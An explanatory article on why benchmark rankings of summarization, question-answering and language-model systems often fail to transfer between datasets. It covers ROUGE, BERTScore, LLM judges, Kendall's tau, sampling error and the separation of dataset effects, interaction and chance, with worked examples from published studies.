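# Why system rankings on one benchmark dataset often fail to transfer to others

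## What a benchmark ranking is and how summaries are scored

In machine learning, a benchmark dataset is a fixed set of test inputs with reference answers. To produce a benchmark ranking, researchers run several systems on the same inputs, score every output with a metric, and list the systems from best to worst by average score. Engineers and researchers use the ranking to choose which system to adopt or build on, but it is a good guide only if the order would be much the same on other data for the same task.

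In text summarization, system rankings on one dataset often do not hold on others. In *Corpora Evaluation and System Bias Detection in Multi-document Summarization*, Dey, Chowdhury and colleagues (2020) ran eight systems on five datasets, and a different system came first on each of four of them.

A ranking depends on the inputs, the references, the metric and the averaging method. Changing any of these can change the order, even if the systems stay the same. The dataset supplies the inputs and references, but researchers choose the metric and averaging method, so two published rankings can disagree for reasons unrelated to the data.

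### Summarization and its datasets

Single-document summarization condenses one text, such as a news article. Multi-document summarization condenses a group of texts, such as twenty reviews of one hotel or several newspapers' reports of one earthquake, into a single summary. These texts may repeat or contradict each other, and Dey and colleagues point out that the field has no standard definition of what a multi-document summary should contain. In practice, each dataset's reference summaries serve as its definition.

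Dey and colleagues compared eight summarization systems, four extractive and four abstractive. An extractive system builds its summary from sentences copied from the source. LexRank and TextRank, both from 2004, link sentences that resemble each other in a network and pick the most central ones. Maximal Marginal Relevance (MMR) picks relevant sentences and marks down those that repeat earlier picks. ICSISumm searches for the set of sentences that covers the most important concepts. An abstractive system writes new wording. The pointer-generator network (PG), an early neural example, either copies each word from the source or takes it from a fixed vocabulary, so it may still copy most of its output. PG-MMR and Hi-MAP add MMR's penalty on repetition to PG. CopyTransformer copies words using a transformer, the architecture behind today's large language models.

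Eight datasets recur in research on how rankings transfer. The table draws on Dey and colleagues for the multi-document datasets (the first five rows) and on *Earlier Isn't Always Better* (Jung, Kang and colleagues, 2019) for most of the rest.

| Dataset | Source documents | References |
|---|---|---|
| DUC (Document Understanding Conference) | Groups of news articles; 30 topics in the 2003 edition, 50 in 2004 | Four hand-made summaries per topic |
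| TAC (Text Analysis Conference) | Groups of newswire articles; 48 topics in 2008, 44 in 2010 | Four summaries per topic |
| Opinosis | User reviews from TripAdvisor, Edmunds and Amazon; 51 topics | About four human-written summaries per topic |
| Multi-News | Groups of news articles; 56,216 topics | Summaries by professional editors at newser.com, 260 words on average |
| CQASumm | The answers to one question on Yahoo! Answers; 100,000 threads | The thread's best answer |
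| CNN/DailyMail | Single online news articles, about 300,000 | Human-written bullet points |
| XSum | Single news articles, about 214,000 | One sentence, mostly by the article's own author |
| PubMed | Single medical journal papers without their abstracts, about 25,000 | The paper's abstract |

DUC and TAC grew out of evaluation contests, and people wrote their reference summaries specifically for evaluation. The large datasets mostly reuse existing text. According to *SummEval*, by Fabbri, Kryściński and colleagues, CNN/DailyMail began as a question-answering dataset before other researchers adapted it for summarization. An abstract and a forum's best answer are different kinds of writing, so a system that produces one well may produce the other badly.

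### ROUGE

Most of these comparisons rest on ROUGE, a family of metrics that count the words or word sequences shared by an output and its reference. ROUGE-1 counts single words:

Recall = matching words ÷ words in the reference

Precision = matching words ÷ words in the output

F1 = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall)

A word that occurs twice in the output but once in the reference counts as one match.

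Suppose the reference is "Flood closes two schools" and a system's output is "Two schools were closed on Monday by the flood". Ignoring capitals, three words match: "flood", "two" and "schools". Recall is 3/4, precision is 3/9 and F1 is 0.46. The output is a good summary, but "closed" doesn't count as a match for "closes", and the other five unmatched words lower precision further. ROUGE programs can reduce words to their stems before matching them, in which case four words match and F1 rises to 0.62.

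Suppose a second system writes "Flood closes two roads". Three of its four words match the reference, so its F1 is 0.75, and the false summary scores higher than the true one. If the reference had been "Two schools closed by flood", the true summary would have scored 0.71 and the false one 0.44. Rewording the reference is enough to reverse the order, and *References Matter* (2025) tests how much such rewording changes the rankings of real systems.

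ROUGE-2 counts pairs of neighbouring words. The nine-word output shares one pair, "two schools", with the original reference. That is one of the reference's three pairs and one of the output's eight, so F1 is 0.18. ROUGE-L looks for the longest series of words that occurs in both texts in the same order, even if other words come between them. Here that is "two schools" again, which gives an F1 of 0.31.

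Papers usually multiply these numbers by 100 and speak of ROUGE points, but they do not all report the same quantity. Dey and colleagues describe ROUGE as a measure of recall, while Jung and colleagues use F1. Adding words to an output can never lower its recall, so the choice matters when systems differ in length. The fragment "Flood closes" has lower recall than the long sentence (2/4 against 3/4), but its precision is perfect and its F1 is higher (0.67 against 0.46).

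Real systems change rank in the same way. In Dey and colleagues' results on TAC, TextRank had the highest ROUGE-1 score, at 44.98 to PG-MMR's 40.44, but PG-MMR led on ROUGE-2, with 14.93 to TextRank's 9.28. Both metrics used the same test inputs and references.

### Embeddings and language-model judges

Embedding-based metrics give credit for different wording. Zhang, Kishore and colleagues (2019), in *BERTScore*, start from a complaint about older word-matching metrics: given the reference "people like foreign cars", two popular ones score "people like visiting places abroad" above "consumers prefer imported cars". Their own metric, BERTScore, works in three steps:

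1. A neural network turns every word of the output and the reference into a vector, a list of numbers that reflects how the sentence uses the word.
2. The metric computes the cosine similarity of every output word with every reference word. It is close to 1 for words with nearly the same vector.
3. Each reference word takes its best match in the output, and the average of these best similarities is recall. The same procedure from the output's side gives precision, and F1 combines them as before.

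"Closed" can therefore earn most of the credit for "closes".

*LLM-ReSum* (2026) counts both ROUGE and embedding-based scores as conventional metrics. The newer alternative is a language-model judge, a large language model that receives the summary, instructions and usually the source, and returns a rating. In *Summarization is Not Dead Yet*, Liu, Whitehouse and colleagues (2026) had five large models rate summaries from 1 to 5 on informativeness, faithfulness, coherence and conciseness, and rank them by overall quality. Because language models tend to favour text like their own, the researchers discarded each model's judgements of its own summaries and averaged the rankings from the other four. The judges did not need a reference for comparison, and the human-written reference was one of the summaries they judged.

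Judges' scores tend to bunch near the top of the scale. In *Preserving What Matters*, Fahimi, Pottanigari and colleagues (2026) scored five models on a dataset of scientific papers, and their averages all fell between 9.01 and 9.42 out of 10. For hallucination, or invented content, the judge gave every model an average of at least 9.97 on each of three public datasets. The models may still differ in quality, but scores this close give little reason to rank one above another.

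### Measuring how far two rankings agree

Kendall's τ compares two rankings by taking the share of system pairs that appear in the same order in both and subtracting the share that appear in opposite orders. If four systems are ranked ABCD on one dataset and BACD on another, only one of the six pairs, AB, changes order, so τ = 5/6 − 1/6 = 0.67. τ ranges from −1 for exactly reversed rankings to 1 for identical ones.

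If no systems tie, τ can be converted into r, the share of pairs whose order is reversed. The share in the same order is 1 − r, so τ = (1 − r) − r = 1 − 2r, and r = (1 − τ)/2. One pair in ten changes order at a τ of 0.8, and half do at a τ of 0, the same as the average from shuffling the systems at random.

Spearman's ρ is the correlation between the systems' rank positions in the two lists. Without ties it equals 1 − 6Σd²/(n(n² − 1)), where n is the number of systems and d is the difference between a system's two positions. For ABCD and BACD, A and B each move one place, so Σd² = 2 and ρ = 1 − 12/60 = 0.8. Squaring d gives longer moves more weight. BADC and ACDB each reverse two of the six pairs in ABCD, so τ is 0.33 for both. But ρ is 0.6 for BADC, where every system moves one place, and 0.4 for ACDB, where B drops from second to last. A τ from one paper and a ρ from another are therefore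 not on the same scale.

Neither coefficient gives extra weight to the top of the list. By both measures, ABDC and BACD are equally close to ABCD, though only BACD has a different winner. The size of the score gaps doesn't affect either coefficient, so swapping two systems a hundredth of a point apart counts as much as swapping two that are ten points apart.

### When metrics and averages disagree

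The same coefficients can compare two metrics on one dataset, or a metric with human opinion. Fabbri and colleagues collected expert ratings of CNN/DailyMail summaries, written by neural systems from 2017 to 2019, and compared each metric's ranking of the systems with the experts' ranking. On relevance, ROUGE-1 had a τ of 0.41 and the F1 version of BERTScore had 0.43, so for both metrics more than a quarter of system pairs were in the opposite order from the experts' ranking. On consistency, which concerns whether the source supports the summary, ROUGE-1 had a τ of 0.53, while BERTScore's F1 had 0.04, hardly better than a random order. BERTScore's recall, computed from the same word similarities, had 0.66.

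Zhang and colleagues found that BERTScore agreed with human judgments better than existing metrics did on machine translation and image captions. That advantage did not fully carry over to summaries, so rankings of metrics, like rankings of systems, can fail to transfer.

ROUGE and language-model judges can disagree about which system is best. Fahimi and colleagues had models summarize two collections, one of financial documents and one of government reports and bills, with documents taken individually and in groups. ROUGE-L and the judge ranked different models first in all four settings. For single documents, the judge ranked GPT-4.1-mini first in both collections, while ROUGE-L ranked Claude 3.7 Sonnet first in the financial collection and Gemini 2.5 Flash first in the governmental one. The researchers had no independent measure of readers' preferences, so these results can't show which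 metric ranked the models better.

Measures don't always disagree that much. In a contest on summarizing doctor-patient conversations, *Robust Summarization of Doctor-Patient Conversations* (2026) reports a ρ of 0.91 across 21 submissions between a metric that matches key terms against a reference and a judge's faithfulness ratings. The references also came from a language model, so the two measures may miss some of the same errors.

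The choice of average can also reverse an order. Suppose system A scores 10, 20, 30, 40 and 50 on five inputs, and system B scores 12, 22, 32, 42 and 20 on the same five. B wins on four of them, but A has the higher mean (30 against 25.6) and median (30 against 22) because B does so badly on the last input. *Better than Average* (2021) recommends replacing the mean with the Bradley–Terry model, which estimates a strength for each system from its wins and losses against the others on each input. That model would put B first, which is sensible for a user who can tolerate an occasional failure, though A might be the better choice in a hospital.

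### Systems and modelling approaches

Some benchmark studies rank systems and others rank modelling approaches. A system is a particular trained model, or a fixed algorithm such as TextRank, that produces outputs. A modelling approach is an architecture and a training procedure, which researchers apply afresh to each dataset. In *Do Question Answering Modeling Improvements Hold Across Benchmarks?*, Liu, Lee and colleagues (2021) define a system as a function from inputs to outputs and a modelling approach as a function from training sets to systems. To score an approach on a benchmark, they train a system on the benchmark's training set and measure its performance on the test set. To compare two benchmarks, they correlate these scores across a collection of approaches and call the result "concurrence". As a rough guideline, they count a Kendall's τ above 0.8 as high, which in the absence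 of ties means that fewer than one pair of approaches in ten changes order between the benchmarks.

Running one trained system on two datasets shows how well it performs on unfamiliar material. To learn whether the underlying approach works well in general, researchers have to retrain the system on each dataset, and the two results can differ. Liu, Lee and colleagues note that a model trained only on SQuAD, a collection of questions about Wikipedia passages, does badly on other question-answering benchmarks. The same approach could still outperform its rivals on each of those benchmarks if researchers retrained all the systems on it.

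Large language models often summarize without any training on the dataset, in which case a ranking compares the systems themselves. Liu, Whitehouse and colleagues used the same five models on all five of their datasets, and the order of the models varied between datasets. Dey and colleagues' results are harder to interpret because they compare four fixed algorithms with four neural networks whose behaviour depends on their training data. When one of those networks falls behind LexRank on a new dataset, the cause may be its architecture or its training texts.

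## Score shifts, chance and true reversals

People use "failure to transfer" for three different events. In a score shift, every system scores lower on a new dataset but the order stays the same. In a chance reversal, two systems swap places because the test set happened to contain inputs that favoured one of them. In a true reversal, one system suits the first dataset better and the other suits the second, so the swap would happen again with fresh inputs from the same two sources. Only a true reversal is a reason to choose different systems for different material.

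### The parts of a score

A simple model splits the average score of a system on a dataset into five parts:

score = overall mean + system effect + dataset effect + interaction + error

The system effect is how far a system's average score across all datasets lies above or below the overall mean. The dataset effect is how far a dataset's average score across all systems lies above or below that mean. Interaction is the part of a score that depends on how well the particular system suits the particular dataset. Error is chance variation, mainly from the choice of test inputs.

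To compare systems A and B on one dataset, subtract B's score from A's. The overall mean and the dataset effect occur in both scores, so they cancel:

A − B = difference in system effects + difference in interactions + difference in errors

A harder dataset does not by itself reverse a ranking. In experiments by Dey and colleagues, LexRank and TextRank both scored three to four ROUGE-1 points lower on CQASumm than on DUC, but LexRank led on both, by 3.28 points on CQASumm and 2.40 on DUC.

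Some datasets shrink the gaps between scores instead of lowering every score by the same amount. If a dataset halved every score, the gaps would also halve and the ranking would stay the same. In this model, such shrinkage counts as interaction, so interaction does not always cause a reversal. Two systems switch places only when interaction favours the weaker one by more than the difference in their system effects.

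Measurement settings can shift scores too. *A Repository of State of the Art and Competitive Baseline Summaries* (Hong, Conroy and colleagues, 2014) reports three different published ROUGE-1 recall figures for CLASSY 04, the best official entry in the 2004 DUC contest: 39.1, 38.3 and 30.8. The papers had used different ROUGE options, such as whether to count function words and where to cut off a long summary. A setting that applies to every system acts much like a dataset effect, and the shift cancels when the systems are compared. If a reader takes one system's score from one paper and its rival's from another, the shift doesn't cancel and can look like a reversal.

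A score shift can't explain the reversal between ICSISumm and CopyTransformer. ICSISumm beat CopyTransformer by 37.31 to 28.54 on DUC but lost by 37.20 to 43.57 on Multi-News, so its lead went from +8.77 points to −6.37. Its average lead was +1.20, and interaction and error together moved the lead 7.57 points above that on DUC and 7.57 below it on Multi-News. Each system has only one average score per dataset, which includes both interaction and error, so separating them requires scores on individual inputs or a repeat of the experiment.

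### Eight systems on five datasets

The table gives the ROUGE-1 scores reported by Dey and colleagues, with each system's rank on the dataset in brackets. The last four systems are the neural ones. PG's score on Opinosis comes from Dey's 2020 thesis on the same experiments.

| System | DUC | TAC | Opinosis | Multi-News | CQASumm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LexRank | 35.56 (4) | 33.10 (3) | 33.41 (1) | 38.27 (7) | 32.22 (2) |
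| TextRank | 33.16 (5) | 44.98 (1) | 26.97 (4) | 38.44 (6) | 28.94 (8) |
| MMR | 30.14 (7) | 30.54 (6) | 30.24 (2) | 38.77 (5) | 29.33 (6) |
| ICSISumm | 37.31 (1) | 28.09 (8) | 27.63 (3) | 37.20 (8) | 28.99 (7) |
| PG | 31.43 (6) | 31.44 (5) | 19.65 (7) | 41.85 (3) | 31.09 (4) |
| PG-MMR | 36.42 (2) | 40.44 (2) | 19.80 (6) | 40.55 (4) | 36.54 (1) |
| CopyTransformer | 28.54 (8) | 31.54 (4) | 20.46 (5) | 43.57 (1) | 30.12 (5) |
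| Hi-MAP | 35.78 (3) | 29.31 (7) | 18.02 (8) | 43.47 (2) | 31.41 (3) |

By these figures, each of the five datasets has a different winner. However, Dey and colleagues write in the paper's text that LexRank did best on CQASumm, although their table gives PG-MMR 36.54 and LexRank 32.22. The thesis repeats this contradiction. The contradiction also affects their claim that the best system on CQASumm reaches 49.9% of the highest score they could get by choosing source sentences with access to the reference summary. That percentage is LexRank's score divided by 64.45, and with PG-MMR's score it would be 57%. The thesis also lists PG at 35.09 on CQASumm instead of 31.09, which would move it from fourth place to second.

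In the model above, dataset effects account for 62% of the variation among these 40 scores (measured by squared distances from the mean), system effects for only 6%, and interaction and error for the remaining 32%. Dataset effects can't reverse rankings. PG-MMR has the best average over the five datasets (34.75) and CopyTransformer the worst (30.85), but interaction and error alone would make the systems' averages differ at least this much. So the table gives no good evidence that any of the eight systems is better in general.

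Kendall's τ leads to a similar conclusion. Between DUC and Multi-News, 8 of the 28 pairs of systems keep their order and 20 reverse it, so τ = (8 − 20)/28 = −0.43. Between DUC and TAC, 12 pairs keep their order and 16 reverse it, so τ = −0.14. Over all ten pairs of datasets, τ ranges from −0.57 (Opinosis and Multi-News) to 0.21 and averages −0.06.

A τ of −0.43 looks like a tendency for good systems on DUC to be bad ones on Multi-News, but eight systems are too few to show that. If two rankings of n systems have nothing to do with each other, the standard deviation of τ, its typical distance from zero, is

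√(2(2n + 5) / (9n(n − 1)))

For eight systems ranked at random, Kendall's τ has a standard deviation of 0.29. Random shuffles give a τ at least as far from zero as −0.14 about 72% of the time, −0.43 about 18% of the time, and −0.57 about 6% of the time. The −0.57 is also the most extreme of ten values. With 30 systems the standard deviation would be 0.13, and a τ of −0.43 would be hard to attribute to chance.

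Still, unrelated rankings are already a serious failure to transfer. An engineer who used the DUC ranking to choose a system for Multi-News would have done no better than by choosing at random, and in this case would have picked the worst of the eight.

The claim that DUC and Multi-News rank systems in opposite orders relies on ROUGE-1. On ROUGE-2, 17 pairs of systems keep their order between the two datasets, 10 reverse it and one ties on DUC, so τ is +0.25. ICSISumm comes third on Multi-News instead of last as on ROUGE-1, only 0.53 points behind CopyTransformer. ROUGE-2 may favor ICSISumm, which is built to cover frequent two-word sequences, because the metric counts something similar.

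### How much a score depends on the test inputs

The calculation with random shuffles tests whether two whole rankings are related, not whether a particular pair of systems truly swapped places. Whether we can tell that a single swap is real depends mostly on how many inputs the test sets contain.

Suppose both systems summarize the same n topics. For each topic, subtract one system's score from the other's to get a paired difference. Subtracting topic by topic removes the difficulty of the topic, just as subtracting averages removed the dataset effect. If the paired differences have a standard deviation of s, the 95% interval around their average is about

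±1.96 × s / √n

Papers rarely report s, the standard deviation of the difference between two systems' scores on each topic. Suppose it is 10 points, as it would be if each system's scores had a standard deviation of 10 across topics and a correlation of 0.5 with the other's. The 95% interval would then be ±2.8 points with 50 topics, the size of DUC 2004, and ±0.3 with 5,000. A one-point lead could therefore easily be due to chance on DUC 2004, but probably not on a test set the size of Multi-News's, which has 5,622 topics.

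Hong and colleagues collected the summaries that twelve extractive systems produced for DUC 2004, scored them all with the same ROUGE settings, and compared each pair of the stronger systems using the Wilcoxon signed-rank test, a paired significance test. On ROUGE-2 recall, the top six systems were within 0.58 points of each other, and none of the differences among them was significant. ICSISumm came first at 9.78, followed by OCCAMS V at 9.76 and RegSum at 9.75. RegSum was the only newer system that beat CLASSY 04 significantly. Two other newer systems had higher averages than RegSum, but significance also depends on how consistent the lead is across topics.

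Their ROUGE-1 results suggest that 10 points is a cautious assumption. DPP scored 39.79, significantly higher than RegSum's 38.57. If the Wilcoxon test behaved like an ordinary t-test, the paired differences would need a standard deviation of roughly 4 points for this 1.22-point gap to be significant on 50 topics. That would narrow the interval on DUC to about ±1.1. However, all of these systems copied sentences into 100-word extracts, and a copying system may differ more from a neural system than from another copying system.

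Systems with nearly equal average scores can produce very different outputs. The ROUGE-2 scores of ICSISumm and OCCAMS V differed by 0.02 points, but on average their summaries of a topic had only about 8% of their combined sentences in common.

Language models on question-answering benchmarks show the same thing. Yang and Wang (2026), in *Benchmark Illusion*, compared models' answers on GPQA, a set of 448 expert-level science questions. Models with accuracy above 60% still gave different answers to between 17% and 32% of the questions, depending on the pair. A question affects the comparison between two models only if one is right and the other wrong, which requires their answers to differ. For two equally accurate models, the 95% interval is therefore at most ±3.8 points if they are the pair that differs least and ±5.2 if they are the pair that differs most. On MMLU-Pro, which has 12,032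 questions, the corresponding limits are ±0.7 and ±1.1. A two-point lead on GPQA could easily vanish on another 448 questions of the same kind.

### Which of the reversals survive

The same arithmetic applies to the 28 pairs in Dey and colleagues' table. With a cautious assumed standard deviation of 10 points, a gap must exceed 2.8 points on DUC and 0.3 on Multi-News to be distinguishable from sampling error. Sixteen pairs exceed these margins on both datasets, and 12 of them reverse order between the two. One of the 12 is ICSISumm and CopyTransformer, whose gap on DUC is three times the margin and would still exceed it if the assumed standard deviation were doubled. A few of the 12 barely exceed the margins, and one or two of the 28 comparisons may do so by chance, but the choice of test topics can't explain most of these reversals.

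That leaves interaction, though not necessarily between a dataset and a fixed system, because the neural systems were trained differently for the two datasets. For seven of the eight systems, the scores on both DUC and Multi-News are identical to those in *Multi-News* (2019), the paper in which Fabbri, Li and colleagues introduced the dataset. They tested networks trained on CNN/DailyMail on DUC, which is too small to train on, but for Multi-News they trained the networks on that dataset. CopyTransformer's two scores therefore come from two different trained systems.

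According to Dey's thesis, the networks tested on TAC were also trained on CNN/DailyMail, those tested on Opinosis were trained on Multi-News, and those tested on CQASumm were trained on 80% of that dataset. The neural systems were therefore trained on the same kind of material they were tested on for two of the five datasets, Multi-News and CQASumm. They took the first four places on Multi-News and four of the first five on CQASumm. They took the last four places on Opinosis, where networks trained on news had to summarize hotel and product reviews. Much of the interaction in the table may come from how well the training data matched the test data, and a network with suitable training might do well on Opinosis too.

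Fabbri, Li and colleagues tried one such change, training networks on Multi-News instead of CNN/DailyMail, but saw no significant improvement when they tested them on DUC. They attributed the weak results to differences between DUC and both training sets. More news articles were evidently not enough, but the experiment doesn't show how the networks would have done with thousands of DUC-style training examples, which don't exist.

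The length limit for the extractive systems' summaries also changed, from 100 tokens (words or pieces of words) on DUC to 300 on Multi-News, to match the longer references. This is sensible for each dataset, but it means the two columns differ in the task as well as the texts.

Some of the numbers need correcting or checking. *Adapting the Neural Encoder-Decoder Framework from Single to Multi-Document Summarization* (Lebanoff, Song and Liu, 2018) introduced PG-MMR and tested several versions of it. The scores of 36.42 on DUC and 40.44 on TAC belong to a version that chose important sentences by comparing them with the reference summaries. Lebanoff, Song and Liu included it to show how well the method could do with perfect sentence selection, but it can't be used in practice because users have no reference summaries. The ordinary version scored 36.88 on DUC and 37.17 on TAC. It would still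 be second on both, so the ROUGE-1 values of τ stay the same.

In the TAC column, the scores that Dey and colleagues report for LexRank, PG and PG-MMR equal those that Lebanoff and colleagues published for the 2011 edition, although Dey and colleagues name the 2008 and 2010 editions as their data. If the other five systems ran on those earlier editions, the column ranks systems on different inputs. TextRank's winning score of 44.98 is especially odd because it is almost 12 points above that of LexRank, which works in much the same way and beats TextRank on three of the other four datasets. The τ between DUC and TAC deserves little weight until someone reruns all eight systems on one edition.

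The DUC and Multi-News columns are sounder, but they show only that several of these systems, as researchers trained and configured them, changed order by more than sampling error can explain. Dey and colleagues attribute the changes to properties of the datasets, such as the overlap between source documents, but training data and length limits varied along with those properties and could also be responsible.

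### Why τ is low among close competitors

τ between two datasets can be low without any interaction if the systems are nearly equal. Suppose two test sets of 50 topics each are drawn from the same pool, and the per-topic score differences between two systems have a standard deviation of 10 points. If the better system ranks first on each test set with probability p, the test sets disagree with probability 2p(1 − p). This pair of systems then adds 1 − 4p(1 − p) on average to a τ that weights every pair equally.

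| True gap in points | p | Chance that the two test sets disagree | Average τ for such pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.64 | 46% | 0.08 |
| 1 | 0.76 | 36% | 0.27 |
| 2 | 0.92 | 14% | 0.71 |
| 4 | 0.998 | 0.5% | 0.99 |

The two test sets here differ only in which topics were drawn by chance. Yet a researcher who compared systems about one point apart would find a τ near 0.27 and might conclude that the datasets measure different abilities. With 5,000 topics in each set, systems half a point apart would almost never change order.

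Larger test sets can't remove interaction, which reverses rankings most often among close competitors. Suppose the true gap between two systems varies from dataset to dataset with a standard deviation of 3 points. If one system is better by 1 point on average, the two will rank in opposite orders on two randomly chosen datasets 47% of the time, however many inputs the datasets contain. If it is better by 6 points, this will happen only 4% of the time.

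The choice of systems can therefore raise or lower τ while the datasets stay the same. For example, four strong systems whose order is completely random from one dataset to the next have an expected τ of 0. Adding four weak systems that always rank below them, and whose own order is also random, gives 28 pairs. The 16 pairs that match a strong system with a weak one always agree, and the other 12 agree half the time, so the expected τ rises to 16/28, or 0.57. The ranking on one dataset still doesn't help predict which strong system will be best on another, which is usually what a reader wants to know.

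It is therefore risky to compare τ values from studies with different line-ups of systems. Rankings tend to be more stable when a line-up mixes old baselines with new systems than when it includes only the leaders. The six leading systems in Hong and colleagues' comparison would probably change order on another 50 topics from the same newspapers.

### Telling interaction from chance with many datasets

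With enough datasets, researchers can directly measure how much rankings disagree by chance. *STRABLE* (2026) does this for a different task, prediction from tables that contain text as well as numbers. Its benchmark has 108 tables, each a separate learning problem, and treats them as a random sample of all the tables a user might have. The researchers repeatedly drew two non-overlapping sets of 54 tables, ranked the prediction methods on each set, and compared the rankings. The average τ was about 0.86, so about 7% of pairs of methods changed order between two samples of the same kind. From this they estimated that the ranking on all 108 tables would have a τ of about 0.93 with the ranking on an unlimited supply of such tables.

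They then looked for real differences between fields. A single field's ranking will differ from the overall one partly by chance, because each field has few tables. So for each of the eight fields, they drew 200 random subsets with the same number of tables and noted the range that contained 95% of the resulting τ values. The ranking on the six food tables had a τ of 0.27 with the full ranking, lower than random sets of six could plausibly produce. Education, at 0.54, was borderline, and the other six fields looked like random samples.

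The comparison with random subsets of equal size makes the food result informative, since a τ of 0.27 from six tables would otherwise be hard to interpret. But this is only one low value among eight, and if the fields were independent and none differed from the rest, at least one would still fall below its range nearly one time in five. The developers offer a plausible explanation, which is that the product reviews in the food tables have an unusually varied vocabulary. More tables of that kind would test it.

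## How often rankings hold from one dataset to another

Published estimates of how often rankings change between datasets differ widely. When researchers retrained the same question-answering approaches on six benchmarks, about one in twelve pairs of approaches changed order between benchmarks. When a different group ran released language models on 24 benchmarks without further training, about one in four pairs did. Much of this difference seems to arise because some of the language models had already been trained on the kind of task in a benchmark and others had not.

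Scores on a single benchmark can't show how often its ranking will hold on other datasets. In *The Benchmarking Epistemology*, Freiesleben and Zezulka (2026) argue that such scores alone show roughly how the models would do on more inputs from the same source, provided the test inputs are numerous, drawn at random from that source and independent of the models. Applying the result to a different dataset, which they call extrapolation, requires further assumptions and evidence. That evidence has to come from running the same systems on many datasets.

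### Retrained approaches mostly kept their order

The fullest evidence that rankings hold predates the spread of large language models. Liu, Lee and colleagues published their question-answering study in 2021 and revised it in 2023, but the 20 modelling approaches they tested date from 2016 to 2020. Ten of these, such as BERT, started from a network already trained on large amounts of general text, while the other ten, such as BiDAF, did not. The researchers trained and tested every approach on 32 benchmarks with six combinations of training settings, for a total of 3,840 runs. An answer counted as correct only if it exactly matched a reference answer.

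People wrote the questions and passages in six of the benchmarks, but under different conditions. SQuAD's question writers could see the Wikipedia passage, so they tended to repeat its words. NewsQA's writers saw only bullet points about a news article. NaturalQuestions uses queries from search logs. QAMR has very short passages, HotpotQA requires readers to combine several facts, and DROP requires reasoning with numbers. The table shows Kendall's τ for each pair of benchmarks.

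| | NewsQA | NaturalQuestions | DROP | HotpotQA | QAMR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SQuAD | 0.87 | 0.84 | 0.77 | 0.92 | 0.94 |
| NewsQA | | 0.82 | 0.83 | 0.92 | 0.87 |
| NaturalQuestions | | | 0.69 | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| DROP | | | | 0.79 | 0.83 |
| HotpotQA | | | | | 0.89 |

The 15 values average 0.84, so about 8% of system pairs changed order. All three values below 0.80 involve DROP. Even at the lowest value, between DROP and NaturalQuestions, roughly 85% of pairs kept the same order.

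These figures are higher because the approaches' scores are widely spread. On SQuAD, the ten approaches without pretraining scored between 64.9 and 73.0, and the ten with it scored between 81.5 and 89.1. Of the 190 pairs, 100 compare an approach from one group with an approach from the other. If all 100 kept their order on every benchmark, the other 90 would need an average τ of 0.66 to produce the overall 0.84, which means about one in six of them would have changed order. The 0.66 is a minimum, because any change of order among the 100 would imply better agreement among the 90. Rankings of similar approaches were therefore less stable than the overall 0.84 suggests, but far more stable than chance would produce.

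Reducing the amount of training data changed the system ranking little until the training set became very small. The ranking from 20,000 of SQuAD's 88,000 training examples had a τ of 0.94 with the ranking from the full set. With 1,000 examples, τ fell to 0.77.

The results may be biased because all 20 approaches had originally been tested on SQuAD, and one of the six combinations of training settings was the one used for SQuAD. Two versions of an approach called DocumentReader did unexpectedly badly on CNN, a benchmark of news passages with blanks to fill in. Liu, Lee and colleagues suspect that some of the preprocessing in these versions suited only SQuAD.

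Image classifiers from the same period also kept their order across datasets. In 2019, Recht and colleagues built a new test set for ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, and ran existing classifiers on it. Scores fell but the order mostly held, so the change was mainly a dataset effect, with little interaction between dataset and classifier. Salaudeen and Hardt (2024) retrained the classifiers on ImageNot, a dataset of similar size but very different content, and the ranking held again. Zhang, Dominguez-Olmedo and Hardt (2026), in *Train-before-Test Harmonizes Language Model Rankings*, treat these results as typical of the older benchmarks, whose rankings transferred well even though scores did not.

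*Low Language Transfer Speech-to-Text* (2026) ranks 21 speech recognition models by their average error rate over 50 languages. The researchers resampled the test set 5,000 times to see which pairs of models would keep their order. When they resampled only the speakers, 201 of the 210 pairs kept their order in at least 97.5% of the samples. When they also resampled the languages, 183 did, and the pairs that no longer did were at most four places apart in the ranking. But an average over 50 languages is much more stable than a score in one language, so these results don't show that a ranking in Finnish would hold in Thai.

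### Benchmarks that broke the pattern

Some of the 32 question-answering benchmarks ranked the approaches differently from SQuAD, and the reasons are instructive.

Each bAbI task consists of short computer-generated stories about a toy world and tests one skill, such as counting. With 900 training examples per task, most approaches scored either almost perfectly or close to chance. With 9,000, nearly all scored almost perfectly on nearly every task. Because so many approaches scored almost alike, the difference between their rankings on bAbI and SQuAD is not evidence that some are better suited to bAbI.

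System rankings on ReCoRD, another fill-in-the-blank benchmark, had a τ of 0.79 with those on SQuAD. ReCoRD's developers had removed every example that one strong system, SAN, answered correctly. SAN had no pretraining and scored 76.2 on SQuAD, above the ten other approaches without pretraining and below the ten with it. The ten stronger approaches ranked in largely the same order on both datasets, but the order of the ten weaker ones on ReCoRD had little relation to their order on SQuAD. The filter had probably removed many of the questions that would have separated the weaker approaches. Developers often filter datasets this way to make them harder, but the result depends on which system they filter against.

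Liu, Lee and colleagues also built artificial benchmarks to find out how little two datasets need to have in common for their rankings to agree. In one, each passage was 150 random words, and each question was a garbled copy of part of the passage with one word missing. The ten approaches without pretraining ranked much as they did on SQuAD. But pretraining brought no benefit on this benchmark, so the full ranking of 20 did not match. With real Wikipedia passages, the ranking of the pretrained approaches still did not match their ranking on human-written benchmarks (τ = −0.19).

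A second artificial benchmark combined facts from the database Wikidata and varied the names, so that a passage might call the town of Decatur "The River City". Its passages weren't natural prose either, but its ranking agreed with SQuAD's for both groups of approaches. The researchers think this is because its questions often required knowledge of how words and relations are connected, which pretraining helps provide. Datasets that look very different can therefore still rank systems similarly if they test the abilities in which the systems differ.

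### Language models compared as released

Developers of large language models each choose their own training data, and evaluators usually test the finished models without retraining them. Rankings then agree much less from one benchmark to another. Zhang and colleagues ran 61 models from six families (Llama, Qwen, Gemma, Pythia, GPT-2 and Yi) on 24 benchmarks, most of them multiple-choice. The average τ was 0.52, so on average about 24% of model pairs changed order between two benchmarks.

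Differences in subject don't explain the disagreement, because benchmarks on the same subject also ranked systems differently. The two mathematics benchmarks had a τ of only 0.55 with each other, and the language-understanding benchmarks averaged 0.54. NQ-Open, a question-answering benchmark that requires a written answer, averaged 0.23 with the rest.

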